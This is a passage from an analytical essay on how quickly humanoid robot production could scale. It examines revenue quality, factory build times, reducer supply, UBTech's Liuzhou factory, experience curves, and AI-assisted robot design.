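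UBTech has gone further toward industrial customers. Full-size humanoids and related services brought in 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 47% of its revenue, and the company lists moving materials, loading and sorting among the robots' industrial uses. But it uses remote control as well as AI models for industrial tasks. A factory saves little by replacing a worker with a remote operator unless one operator can look after several robots. The Walker S2's low productivity also makes a quick payback unlikely. Some factories may be buying humanoids to gain experience with them, in the hope that later models will save money.

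Repeat orders would show whether the experience was worth paying for. A factory that bought 100 robots, ran them for a year and then bought 500 more would be good evidence for the loop, especially if it paid full price without a subsidy. The makers' results cited here include revenue and robot numbers, but not how many industrial customers bought again. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that the industry had moved from demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots to real commercial use. He may be right about the direction, but he gave no breakdown of sales to support the claim.

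Reuters reports that Chinese regulators are questioning whether revenue from projects backed by local governments reflects demand from independent customers. Many of these projects are data-collection centres, where people train robots by having them repeat tasks, or joint ventures in which a local government may provide 80 to 90% of the initial investment. The venture buys robots, and the maker records the sale as revenue. That revenue supports a higher valuation and helps the maker qualify for a stock-market listing.

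Public money can thus attract private money before any robot has earned a profit. One person close to humanoid investors told Reuters that some companies would lose 60 to 70% of their value if they could not count revenue from data-collection centres, though this is a single anonymous estimate. A senior banker was doubtful about demand, asking, "What's the use case? Is it just people's robots dancing around?"

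The regulators are worried about valuations and the quality of revenue, a narrower concern than overcapacity. But China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times, and they shipped only 14,400 robots in 2025, an average of about 100 each. Many could run short of money if listings stay difficult and local governments buy less.

The data-collection centres may still be useful to the industry. If later robots learn from the recordings to work faster or handle more tasks, the robots that earned nothing in the centres will have helped them earn more, and the local government will in effect have paid for research. The return depends on whether the data improve robots enough for ordinary customers to want them, which can't be judged from a maker's sales to the centres.

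## Spending the money on workers, factories and parts

A robot maker that spends its profits on expansion has to hire people first. Workers still do much of the assembly, builders put up the factory, and technicians install and adjust its machines. Suppliers also hire when their orders grow. The robot maker Agility, for example, plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab factory, where it aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year. A reinvestment loop can therefore raise the demand for manual work in its early years, even while its robots take over manual jobs elsewhere.

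### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought expects AI to master office work before manual work, partly because there are plenty of written records of office work, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. It therefore divides an industrial explosion into three stages, and the first needs no new robots.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed instructions from AI systems. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. It could also use the recordings to improve the layout and methods of a whole factory, or to coordinate everyone on a large building project. Firms could in principle adopt this quickly, but workers would have to accept the monitoring and regulators allow it.

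In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually replace the workers. People keep the tasks at which they have the largest advantage over robots, until robots are better at everything. Forethought thinks the first capable robots may specialise in making more robots, because no other job would be worth as much. Many may be humanoids at first, since existing equipment suits human operators, but robots in factories designed for machines alone would probably have other shapes.

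The third stage, nanotechnology, is much more speculative. Very small machines would build things from the atomic scale up. Forethought argues that small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can take in materials through it. It doesn't think any of the stages is inevitable, because people could decide to stop.

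### Could directed workers produce ten times as much?

Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise total physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three factors, which come to 12, and rounds down.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, and US labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour |
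| Better-run firms | 3 | Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations multiplies it by 1.7 to 3.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | Forethought's judgement that office workers would switch to manual jobs |

The first factor comes from two studies of differences between workers in the same firm. "Best" means three standard deviations above the mean, or roughly one worker in 700. AI instructions would have to bring nearly everyone up to that level. They could tell a fitter which part comes next and warn her about a common mistake, but couldn't give her stronger arms or years of practice. The pay range is weaker evidence, because pay also depends on the employer and the region.

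Differences between firms are larger, but AI direction could remove only some of them. Productive firms often have better machines, which Forethought allows for by using two standard deviations instead of three. These firms may also have better workers, in which case the first two factors partly double-count the gain.

No study supports the third factor. The number of manual workers can double only if enough people leave office jobs, and the newcomers would need tools, vehicles and factory space. If physical output rose by 0.6% for every 1% increase in labour while equipment stayed the same, doubling both the number of workers and what each one can do would multiply output by 2.3 rather than 4. The full threefold gain from better-run firms would bring the total to about seven. The 0.6% figure is only illustrative, and more equipment would raise the total again, but that equipment would have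 to be built first.

Forethought has a similar doubt. In estimating how much AI direction could shorten the doubling time of a factory's equipment, it calls the sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms "aggressive" because new factories are hard to build quickly. It uses a factor of two to four instead. A gain of that size would still be enormous, though it would happen only once. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of 26% a year, but that growth would end once workers were as productive as instructions could make them.

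Robot output could grow much more than tenfold in the meantime, because robot makers employ few people and can hire more from other industries. A humanoid factory could, for example, hire the best technicians from a washing machine factory. Robot makers are therefore limited more by wages than by the size of the population.

### Wages and the first robots to replace new hires

Robot makers that expand faster than they can train people have to offer higher pay. This makes each robot more expensive, but the effect on the reinvestment loop also depends on what happens to pay outside the robot industry.

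The earlier customer, who runs Agility's Digit for two shifts at human speed, could grow its fleet by 11% a year. If wages make up 30% of the $220,000 cost and robot makers have to raise them by 20%, that growth falls to about 9%, assuming the customer's own workers get no raise. If their pay also rises by 20%, each robot saves the customer almost $21,000 more a year, and the fleet could grow by about 18%. Robots therefore become more attractive to buy when wages rise generally, but less attractive when a labor shortage raises pay only in robot factories. In either case, customers will have to wait for robots if the factory can't fill its vacancies, however much money they have.

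Forethought is unsure whether manual wages would rise or fall. AI could make physical work more valuable by directing it, but former office workers would compete for the jobs. Pay might also become more equal, because workers who follow the same instructions are more interchangeable.

A robot starts to replace new hires when its yearly cost falls below the cost of the human work it does. For the same Digit customer, this happens at 77% of human speed. Agility, which makes Digit, could use the robots much sooner because it pays the build cost instead of the price. At Sankar's estimated build and servicing costs, Agility would break even at about 43% of human speed, or 29% if the build cost halved. These figures leave out the cost of supervision and assume the robot would otherwise sit unused. If a customer would rent it for $102,000 a year, Agility would give up that income by keeping the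 robot.

According to a separate survey of robot skills by Epoch AI, robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work, and one working at a tenth does two. On that schedule, Agility's break-even point would fall to about 24% of human speed, so only the faster robot would be worth using.

Some tasks have already passed this threshold if the makers' figures are right. ROBOTERA (2026), a Beijing company, says its humanoids feed more than 1,500 parcels an hour into sorting lines at Chinese postal centres, about as many as experienced workers. Unlike this single repetitive task, building a robot involves many different ones, so robots will probably take over a factory's carrying and stacking years before its wiring. If carrying and stacking took up 20% of the workers' hours and robots did all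 of it, the same staff could make 25% more robots. Robots would have to replace half of the workers' hours to double output per worker, and 90% to raise it tenfold.

### Where robot production starts from

Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production could grow in factories run by ordinary managers, engineers and workers. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves of capable robots. Their starting figures for 2025 are below. The doubling times are for yearly production, not the total number of robots in existence, and come from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

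| Type | 2025 production | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures appear to be accumulated totals, since wheeled robots at this doubling time would reach only about 110 million a year. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid figure much more speculative than the rest, because a few thousand robots are easier to double than a few hundred thousand. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more. Chinese makers sell entry-level four-legged models for about $1,600, and their prices are over 90% lower than those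 of the American Boston Dynamics.

So far, humanoids have kept to the six-month trend, which implies about 64,000 robots in 2026, about 21,000 of them in the first half. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the research firm Smart Analytics Global credits AgiBot with 8,400 shipments in those six months and 44% of the market, which implies about 19,000 worldwide. The higher count that AgiBot prefers implies about 22,500. China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, which would require a very steep rise in the second half. Cheap models for homes may supply much of that rise. PrimeBOT, whose personal robots start at about $3,000, made 5,000 in two weeks, but that is weak evidence of how fast anyone could produce humanoids for factory work.

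### Lessons from wartime production

Denain and Rivière look at wars to see how far a sudden jump in demand could raise these rates. For each product, they compare the yearly growth multiple before and after the shock. A multiple of 2 means production doubled in a year. The last column divides the multiple after the shock by the multiple before it.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
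| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the growth multiple by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. A shock of that size would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots from 10 months to between 5 and 8, and the doubling time for arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months.

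The American planes and tanks came largely from existing industry, because the government could order car factories to switch to weapons. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with vast public funding. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, could at first be made in small workshops, and production later passed 2 million a year. Humanoids probably fall between these cases. Car plants could make some of the parts and do the final assembly, but several of the precision parts come from a small industry.

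It isn't clear whether the wartime record is too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. A government at war can redirect whole industries, which a robot maker can't do. But robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, and demand for them would not disappear when a war ended, as demand for tanks did.

### Factories and the people to run them

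Higher demand can't raise production much above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if cost doesn't matter, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars. Fitting out a factory takes more effort than putting up the building, because technicians have to install precision machines, test them and work out the production process.

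These delays greatly slow a loop that funds itself. In the fast case from earlier, the stock of robots doubles in about eight months if new robots arrive immediately. The doubling time rises to about 14 months if every new robot has to wait nine months for a factory, and to 22 months if the wait is two years. A Chinese owner could therefore double a fleet much faster than an American owner with equally profitable robots.

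Denain and Rivière also work out what it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure. They assume that the 70,000-square-foot RoboFab factory will reach only 60% of its target, or about 6,000 robots a year. That is 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, 10 million robots would require about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

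The staffing estimate looks low. It works out to 8 to 24 hours of work per robot, if each person works 2,000 hours a year. At RoboFab's planned staffing and 60% of its target output, each robot would take about 167 hours, and making 10 million a year would require more than 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab's figure is higher than theirs but does not account for economies of scale. Larger factories should need less labor per robot, but they would have to cut it about sevenfold to reach even 24 hours. Neither figure includes the people who make the parts.

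Finding even 800,000 workers would be possible in a country the size of China. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and Denain and Rivière think companies could train people while the factories are being built. A shortage of the technicians who install and adjust the machines seems more likely to cause delays.

### The parts that run out first

Most of a humanoid's parts are easy to find. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings, wiring and small motion sensors are similarly plentiful.

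The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids, some 30 times the 2025 figure. The supply of a third type, the strain wave gear, would be enough for about a million humanoids. After reducers, the next limits are force sensors and precise position sensors, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and then roller screws, at 1.5 million.

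These limits assume that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, so the real limits are lower. More dexterous hands would lower them further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has let some robots do precise work with simple grippers.

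Reducer makers can also expand. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, while computer chips need nanometres, and factories can make reducers without clean rooms. Given current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand jumped, they think production could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Investors in the loop therefore have to pay for reducer factories as well as robot factories, and even a robot maker with plenty of cash can run short of parts if its suppliers doubted the boom and didn't expand.

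### What the world might make in 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year. Wartime growth rates alone would raise yearly production to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million four-legged robots by the end of 2030. Their estimates are mostly lower once they allow for factories and parts. The table gives yearly production in millions.

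| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | above 15 |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

Humanoid production grows at full speed for only about two years in this scenario, because companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, so the lower estimates are modest. Denain and Rivière assume that production is doubling every nine months just before the jump, and at that pace it would reach 3.2 million in 2030 anyway. Only the 5–10 million range requires the extra demand to make production grow faster.

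Others expect a faster or slower expansion. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd argues that robots could become a major part of the workforce quickly once they can do many physical jobs, because production costs tend to fall sharply as volume rises. In a LessWrong discussion of the same estimates, under the same title, a reader objected that car makers wouldn't convert all their factories to making robots, since people would still want cars, and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots.

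The slow forecast and Epoch's plausible range are closer than they look, because they differ mainly over what happens after 2030, when robots might be doing a substantial share of the building. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and stayed there, the world would have made 100 million humanoids by about 2040, some 13 years after the jump in demand. If production kept doubling every year, it would reach that total by about the end of 2033.

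### The Liuzhou factory

UBTech's new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, is an early test of whether robots can do that. It opened on 12 September 2026, and the company describes it as a place where robots make robots. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) gives its area as 14,000 square metres and its planned capacity as more than 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes. The factory makes the legged Walker S and the Cruzr, which Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* describes as a wheeled model for logistics and service work.

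The division of labour in Liuzhou is as follows:

| Job | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Unstacking, stacking, loading and carrying materials | Cruzr robots, alongside people |
| Moving goods between the store and the production areas | Driverless carts and forklifts |
| Lifting and positioning heavy parts | Power-assisted lifting arms and rotating workbenches |
| Driving screws | Workers, with help from robotic arms and an automatic tightening system |
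| Precision assembly | Special machines, robotic arms and people |
| Scheduling and tracking parts | Software that UBTech developed with Siemens |

UBTech's own robots mostly bring materials to the people and other machines that do the assembly. According to Sözcü, humanoids there do not put together another humanoid from start to finish. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, which would take one person about five and a half hours to fasten at ten seconds a screw. Robotic arms help with this work, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, but arms have helped to make other robots for years. UBTech's use of its own products in the factory is newer, though ordinary driverless vehicles already do some of the carrying there.

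Other new factories also rely on people more than their publicity suggests. A plant in Foshan, billed as China's first fully automated humanoid line when it opened in March 2026, also has a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year. According to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, people there still wire sensitive electronics by hand, adjust the workstations and clamp finished robots into the test equipment. The car maker XPeng announced an automated line for its IRON humanoid in September 2026 after completing one robot on it. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that this doesn't demonstrate volume production.

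The capacity figures for Liuzhou are also targets. UBTech had planned capacity for 5,000 industrial humanoids in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026) reports that UBTech moved the 10,000 target up to 2026 when it signed an agreement with Siemens in March. The factory opened six months later, which is consistent with Epoch's figures for fast construction in China. However, work on it may have begun before the agreement.

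At one robot every ten minutes, the line would need about 1,670 hours to make 10,000 robots, roughly a year of single shifts. UBTech could therefore raise production well above the planned figure by adding shifts, if it had the staff, parts and test equipment. Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*), so at full pace at least 24 would be under test at any time. The factory's planned output per square foot is about a quarter lower than Denain and Rivière assume, so making 10 million humanoids a year at Liuzhou's density would need about 150 million square feet instead of 110 million.

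UBTech still sells far fewer robots than the factory could make. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) also reports that the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a year's sales would use about 18% of the planned capacity. Sales have risen so steeply that they could soon fill the factory if the growth continued. But Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a new joint venture with C&D, a supply-chain and property company, aims to sell at least 10,000 robots by 2030. That is about one year's planned output from Liuzhou, spread over roughly four years, so UBTech will have to find other buyers to fill the factory.

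## Spending the money on better designs

UBTech would find more buyers for its Liuzhou robots if they cost less, worked faster or lasted longer. Any of these changes would also let a fleet pay for more of its own growth. Halving the $220,000 cost of Agility's Digit would raise fleet growth from 11% to 42% a year for the customer who runs it for two shifts at human speed. Growth nearly quadruples because the customer can buy twice as many robots with the same earnings, while the number that wear out stays the same.

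Makers can turn money into better robots in two ways. They can produce more, because people who build thousands of robots find cheaper ways to build them. They can also pay for research into new designs, though this leaves less money for factories.

### Learning from production

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means everything produced so far, including units that have since worn out. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law:

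cost = c₀·(Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, c₀ is the cost when Q = Q₀, and b measures how steeply cost falls. If cost halves after n doublings of output, then 2^(−bn) = 1/2, so b = 1/n. With n = 3, each doubling cuts cost by 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. A robot that cost $100,000 when its maker had built 1,000 would cost about $79,000 after 2,000, $63,000 after 4,000 and $50,000 after 8,000.

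Forethought collected estimates of n for other industries to judge how quickly robots might get cheaper. The last column converts them into percentages.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost (n) | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
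| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The larger b is, the sooner this happens, but Forethought says it has no trustworthy curve for robots. The figure in the last row comes from *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, a forecast by the investment firm ARK Invest. Forethought notes that ARK doesn't provide the raw data.

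Costs can fall at very different speeds for the same n. According to Epoch's figures, humanoid production doubles every six months and robotic arm production every eight years. With n = 3, the cost of a humanoid would halve in a year and a half, while the cost of a robotic arm would take about 24 years to halve.

Cheaper robots also help less if the buildings, tools and power they need stay expensive. If those other costs make up half of what an owner spends, halving the robot's cost lowers the total by only a quarter. Forethought similarly says that one kind of equipment could hold back growth if its cost falls slowly as more of it is made and nothing can replace it.

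It is also hard to tell whether production causes the savings. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compare Wright's law with a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, however much anyone produces. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, then Q = Q₀·e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

cost = c₀·e^(−brt),

which is also an exponential fall over time. Data from a steadily growing industry therefore fit both laws equally well. The difference matters to an investor who wants to make robots cheap by building a great many of them early. Under Wright's law that could work, but under Moore's law the investor would just be buying more robots before the price came down. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper robots sell better.

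### What robot prices show

The average industrial robot cost $46,000 in 2010 and $27,000 in 2017, according to Inbolt, a robotics company. At ARK's learning rate of 50%, cumulative output would have had to rise by 70% to explain this 41% drop. At 21%, it would have had to rise fivefold, which is unlikely in an industry that had been building robots for decades. These prices suggest fast learning, provided that the average robot of 2017 did the same work as the average robot of 2010. If buyers had moved to smaller robots, the average price would have fallen even if no model had become cheaper.

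ARK's forecast shows how much robot prices depend on production volume. ARK expected industrial robots to cost less than $11,000 by 2025, while the Boston Consulting Group expected about $24,000. ARK also expected sales to rise from roughly 380,000 robots in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025. Epoch counted 570,000 robotic arms made in 2025, about a sixth of that. Even if ARK was right about the learning rate, the industry had far less production to learn from than ARK expected.

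Unitree's prices are a more recent record. The table combines figures from Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* and Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The 2024 humanoid price is calculated from the 35.7% fall that Cheng reports for the next period.

| Robot | Period | Units sold | Average price (yuan) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Four-legged | 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 |
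| Four-legged | January–September 2025 | 17,946 | 27,200 |
| Humanoid | 2023 | 5 | nearly 600,000 |
| Humanoid | 2024 | 410 | about 261,000 |
| Humanoid | January–September 2025 | 3,551 | 167,600 |

The four-legged robots are the better test, because Unitree has sold so many of them. Counting from 2022, its cumulative sales went from 2,403 to more than 30,000 by September 2025, or about 3.6 doublings. The average price fell 30%, or only about 9% per doubling.

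Unitree's prices are a poor measure of its costs, though, because its profit margins rose. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 44% for the whole company in 2022, when most of its revenue came from four-legged robots. By 2025, the margin on those robots was 55.5%. The cost of making one therefore fell from about 21,500 yuan to 12,100, or about 15% per doubling. At that rate, cost halves after 4.4 doublings, toward the slow end of Forethought's range. Unitree had sold robots before 2022, so the true number of doublings is smaller and the learning rate somewhat higher. If Unitree shifted toward cheaper models, the true learning rate would be lower, because some of the fall in cost would come from making simpler products.

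That shift is clear in humanoids. Unitree's first model, the H1, was full-size. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that the medium-sized G1 followed in May 2024, starting at 85,000 yuan, and the compact R1 in 2025, starting at 29,900 yuan. More than three-quarters of the fall in the average price since 2023 came in 2024, the year the G1 came out. RethinkX, a research group that expects rapid automation, nevertheless presents a price drop from $85,000 to $25,000 at "one leading manufacturer" as an experience curve. Those prices match Unitree's, and they are for different kinds of robot.

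Unitree also cut humanoid prices to speed up commercial use and gain market share, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Its gross margin on humanoids was still 62.9% in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests it was not selling them below cost. Its margins have shrunk since then, so any price cuts in 2026 are weaker evidence that its costs fell.

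Part of the low cost comes from Unitree's four-legged robots. Cheng reports that the company makes its own motors and gear reducers and uses the same joint drives, battery management and software in its four-legged robots and its humanoids. The humanoids therefore benefited from the experience of building tens of thousands of other robots, which a learning rate based on humanoid sales alone would leave out. The effect of government support is harder to separate out, because a grant that lowered Unitree's rent or the price of its parts would look the same in its accounts as learning.

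Estimates for other humanoids suggest faster learning. RethinkX cites a Goldman Sachs finding that manufacturing costs fell by about 40% in one year. If output doubled twice in that year, as Epoch's trend implies, costs fell by about 23% per doubling. Agility's cost targets for 1,000 and 10,000 robots a year imply a 24% fall per doubling. But Agility's figures are plans, and they depend on yearly rather than cumulative output. The savings a large factory gets from buying parts in bulk and keeping its machines busy disappear if orders fall, while lessons about how to build the robot should last longer.

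The reinvestment loop depends on the price of a robot that can do paid work. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of about $12,000 for Unitree's G1, $4,300 for its R1 Air, and $30,000 to more than $130,000 for comparable foreign robots. Cheaper compact humanoids don't help a warehouse that needs a full-size machine to lift boxes, except where the two share parts.

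### Why research gets harder

A maker learns from production how to build its present robot more cheaply, but that experience may never lead to a stronger hand or a faster walk. Research can raise what a robot earns as well as lower its cost. However, returns to research tend to fall, because engineers make the easy improvements first and later researchers have more to learn before they can add anything.

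In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that keeping progress constant took more and more researchers. For four decades from the early 1970s, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers. Transistor numbers doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of transistors took about 0.2 doublings of research effort.

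That is the figure for chips in Forethought's table. The figures for agriculture and the whole economy come from the same work, so they also measure research effort, although Forethought lists them under production. Estimates based on research effort should not be added to estimates based on production, because companies do research while they produce, and an experience curve based on production already includes the savings from that research.

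If robots get harder to improve the way the whole economy has, with n = 3, makers will need 2³ = 8 times the research effort each time robots become twice as good, just to keep up the same pace of improvement. If robots follow chips instead, makers will need only 15% more. A successful loop could pay for some of this extra research. With n = 3, a maker that doubled its research effort every year could keep doubling the quality of its robots every three years.

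But even a robot maker with plenty of money can run short of engineers, just as it can run short of factory workers. AI systems that could do engineering work would ease this shortage, because companies could add design work by buying computing power. Forethought guesses that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and thinks the pace could be much faster if AI could do the research.

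How much AI would speed up robot development depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose a new robot takes 12 months to develop, with eight months for design and analysis and four for building and testing prototypes. An AI system that did the design instantly would triple the pace, and further gains would require less testing. If the returns to robot research fell as they have in the whole economy, progress would slow to its old pace once robots were 1.44 times as good, since 1.44³ is about 3. If returns fell as slowly as they have for chips, robots would first have to become more than 200 times as good. How quickly returns fall matters as much as how capable the AI is.

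Testing is slow partly because some faults take a long time to appear. A robot that runs without a break for five years works 43,800 hours. A maker could log the same total in 18 days by running 100 robots at once, but each would run for only 438 hours, so the test would miss a gear that fails after 3,000 hours. Makers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then have to show that parts fail in the same way as in normal use.

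Money still helps with testing, since a maker with more robots can try more designs at once. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will first need physical equipment for experiments. Robots already at work can also serve as test machines, as Figure's did at BMW.

### What AI has designed so far

Engineers have long trained robots automatically while designing their bodies by hand. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) described automatic design as still "in its infancy" after three decades of research. Earlier design programs mostly tested thousands or millions of random variations in simulation and kept the best.

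Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient automatic design of robots* how much faster the search could be. They started with a simulated block of soft material that had 64 holes and 64 muscles in random places. Their program simulated the block's movement, calculated how each hole and muscle affected its speed, and adjusted them all together. After ten attempts, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the block had legs and walked at half its own length per second. Across 100 random starting blocks, the average speed was 0.45 body lengths per second, compared with 0.31 when the program could change only the shape and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles.

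The researchers then cast the design in silicone, and it walked significantly faster than a robot made from an unoptimised design. But it was far from a useful machine. It ran on air from an outside supply, walked over ground dusted with cornstarch, and took several manual steps to make. Matthews and colleagues warned that their way of changing the body might not work with metal parts and rotary motors, which most working robots have.

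In 2025, MIT researchers used AI to improve parts of a robot they had designed, as Shipps (2025) describes in *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land better*. The researchers chose which parts the program could change and had it generate 500 shapes. They tested the shapes in simulation, used the best 12 to guide the next batch, and repeated the process five times. The program replaced the robot's straight links with curved ones that stored more energy before a jump. The new robot jumped about two feet on average, 41% higher than the researchers' own version. A redesigned foot improved its landings by 84%, measured by how often it fell.

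The best work of 2026 designs the body and its control software together, since a longer leg is an improvement only if the software can keep the robot balanced on it. *BRIDGE* (2026), a project from Carnegie Mellon University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company JoyIn AI, applies this to an 88-centimetre humanoid:

1. The designers start from a standard model of the human body and decide which joints a small robot can do without.
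2. They give each joint the smallest available motor and adjust the limbs to make room for it.
3. They train control software to copy recorded human movements in simulation.
4. When a movement fails because a motor is too weak, they fit a stronger one, recalculate the whole body and train the software again.

Three other projects have measured gains on physical robots. *SurGE* (2026) optimised the springs that assist a legged robot. *Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026) trained one AI model to propose a robot, control it and predict its performance, then used the model to redesign ALOHA, an existing pair of research arms, for flinging open a crumpled cloth. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) trained a single controller for many leg shapes, then searched for the legs that used the least energy. The gains below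 come from physical tests, except those for *BRIDGE*, which come from simulation.

| Project | Task | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SurGE* | Movement with spring-assisted legs | Hand-tuned springs | 38% lower score on the measure it set out to minimise |
| Ha and colleagues | Flinging open a cloth | Original ALOHA arms | 73% smaller position error and 30% lower top joint speed |
| *BRIDGE* | Copying human movements | Best of three existing small humanoids | 94.8% of movements completed, up from 92.7%, and 36% smaller joint error |
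| Boekel and colleagues | Walking an inspection route | Medium-length legs without springs engaged | 18.6% less energy per distance |
| Boekel and colleagues | Carrying 2 kilograms | The same | 35.7% less energy per distance |

The result for the arms is the most convincing, because the baseline was an existing design and the researchers tested both versions on the same job. The position error fell from 13 to 3.5 centimetres. The model changed the lengths of the arms and mounted them upside down behind the table, so they could swing the cloth underarm. But the model can only combine features from its training data, so one trained on four-legged robots can't design a six-legged one. The model also doesn't check whether a part is strong enough, so an engineer still has to.

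The energy savings look less impressive against a stronger baseline. Simply engaging the springs would have produced some of the saving. In simulation, optimising the springs alone saved 7.3% on the inspection route, compared with 12.6% for springs and leg lengths together. An older search method found a design that used 4% less energy on that route than the new method's design, but performed slightly worse with a load.

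*BRIDGE* reports a small increase in completed movements and a larger advantage in copying people closely. Close copying was the purpose of the design, but it would not necessarily make a robot better at warehouse work.

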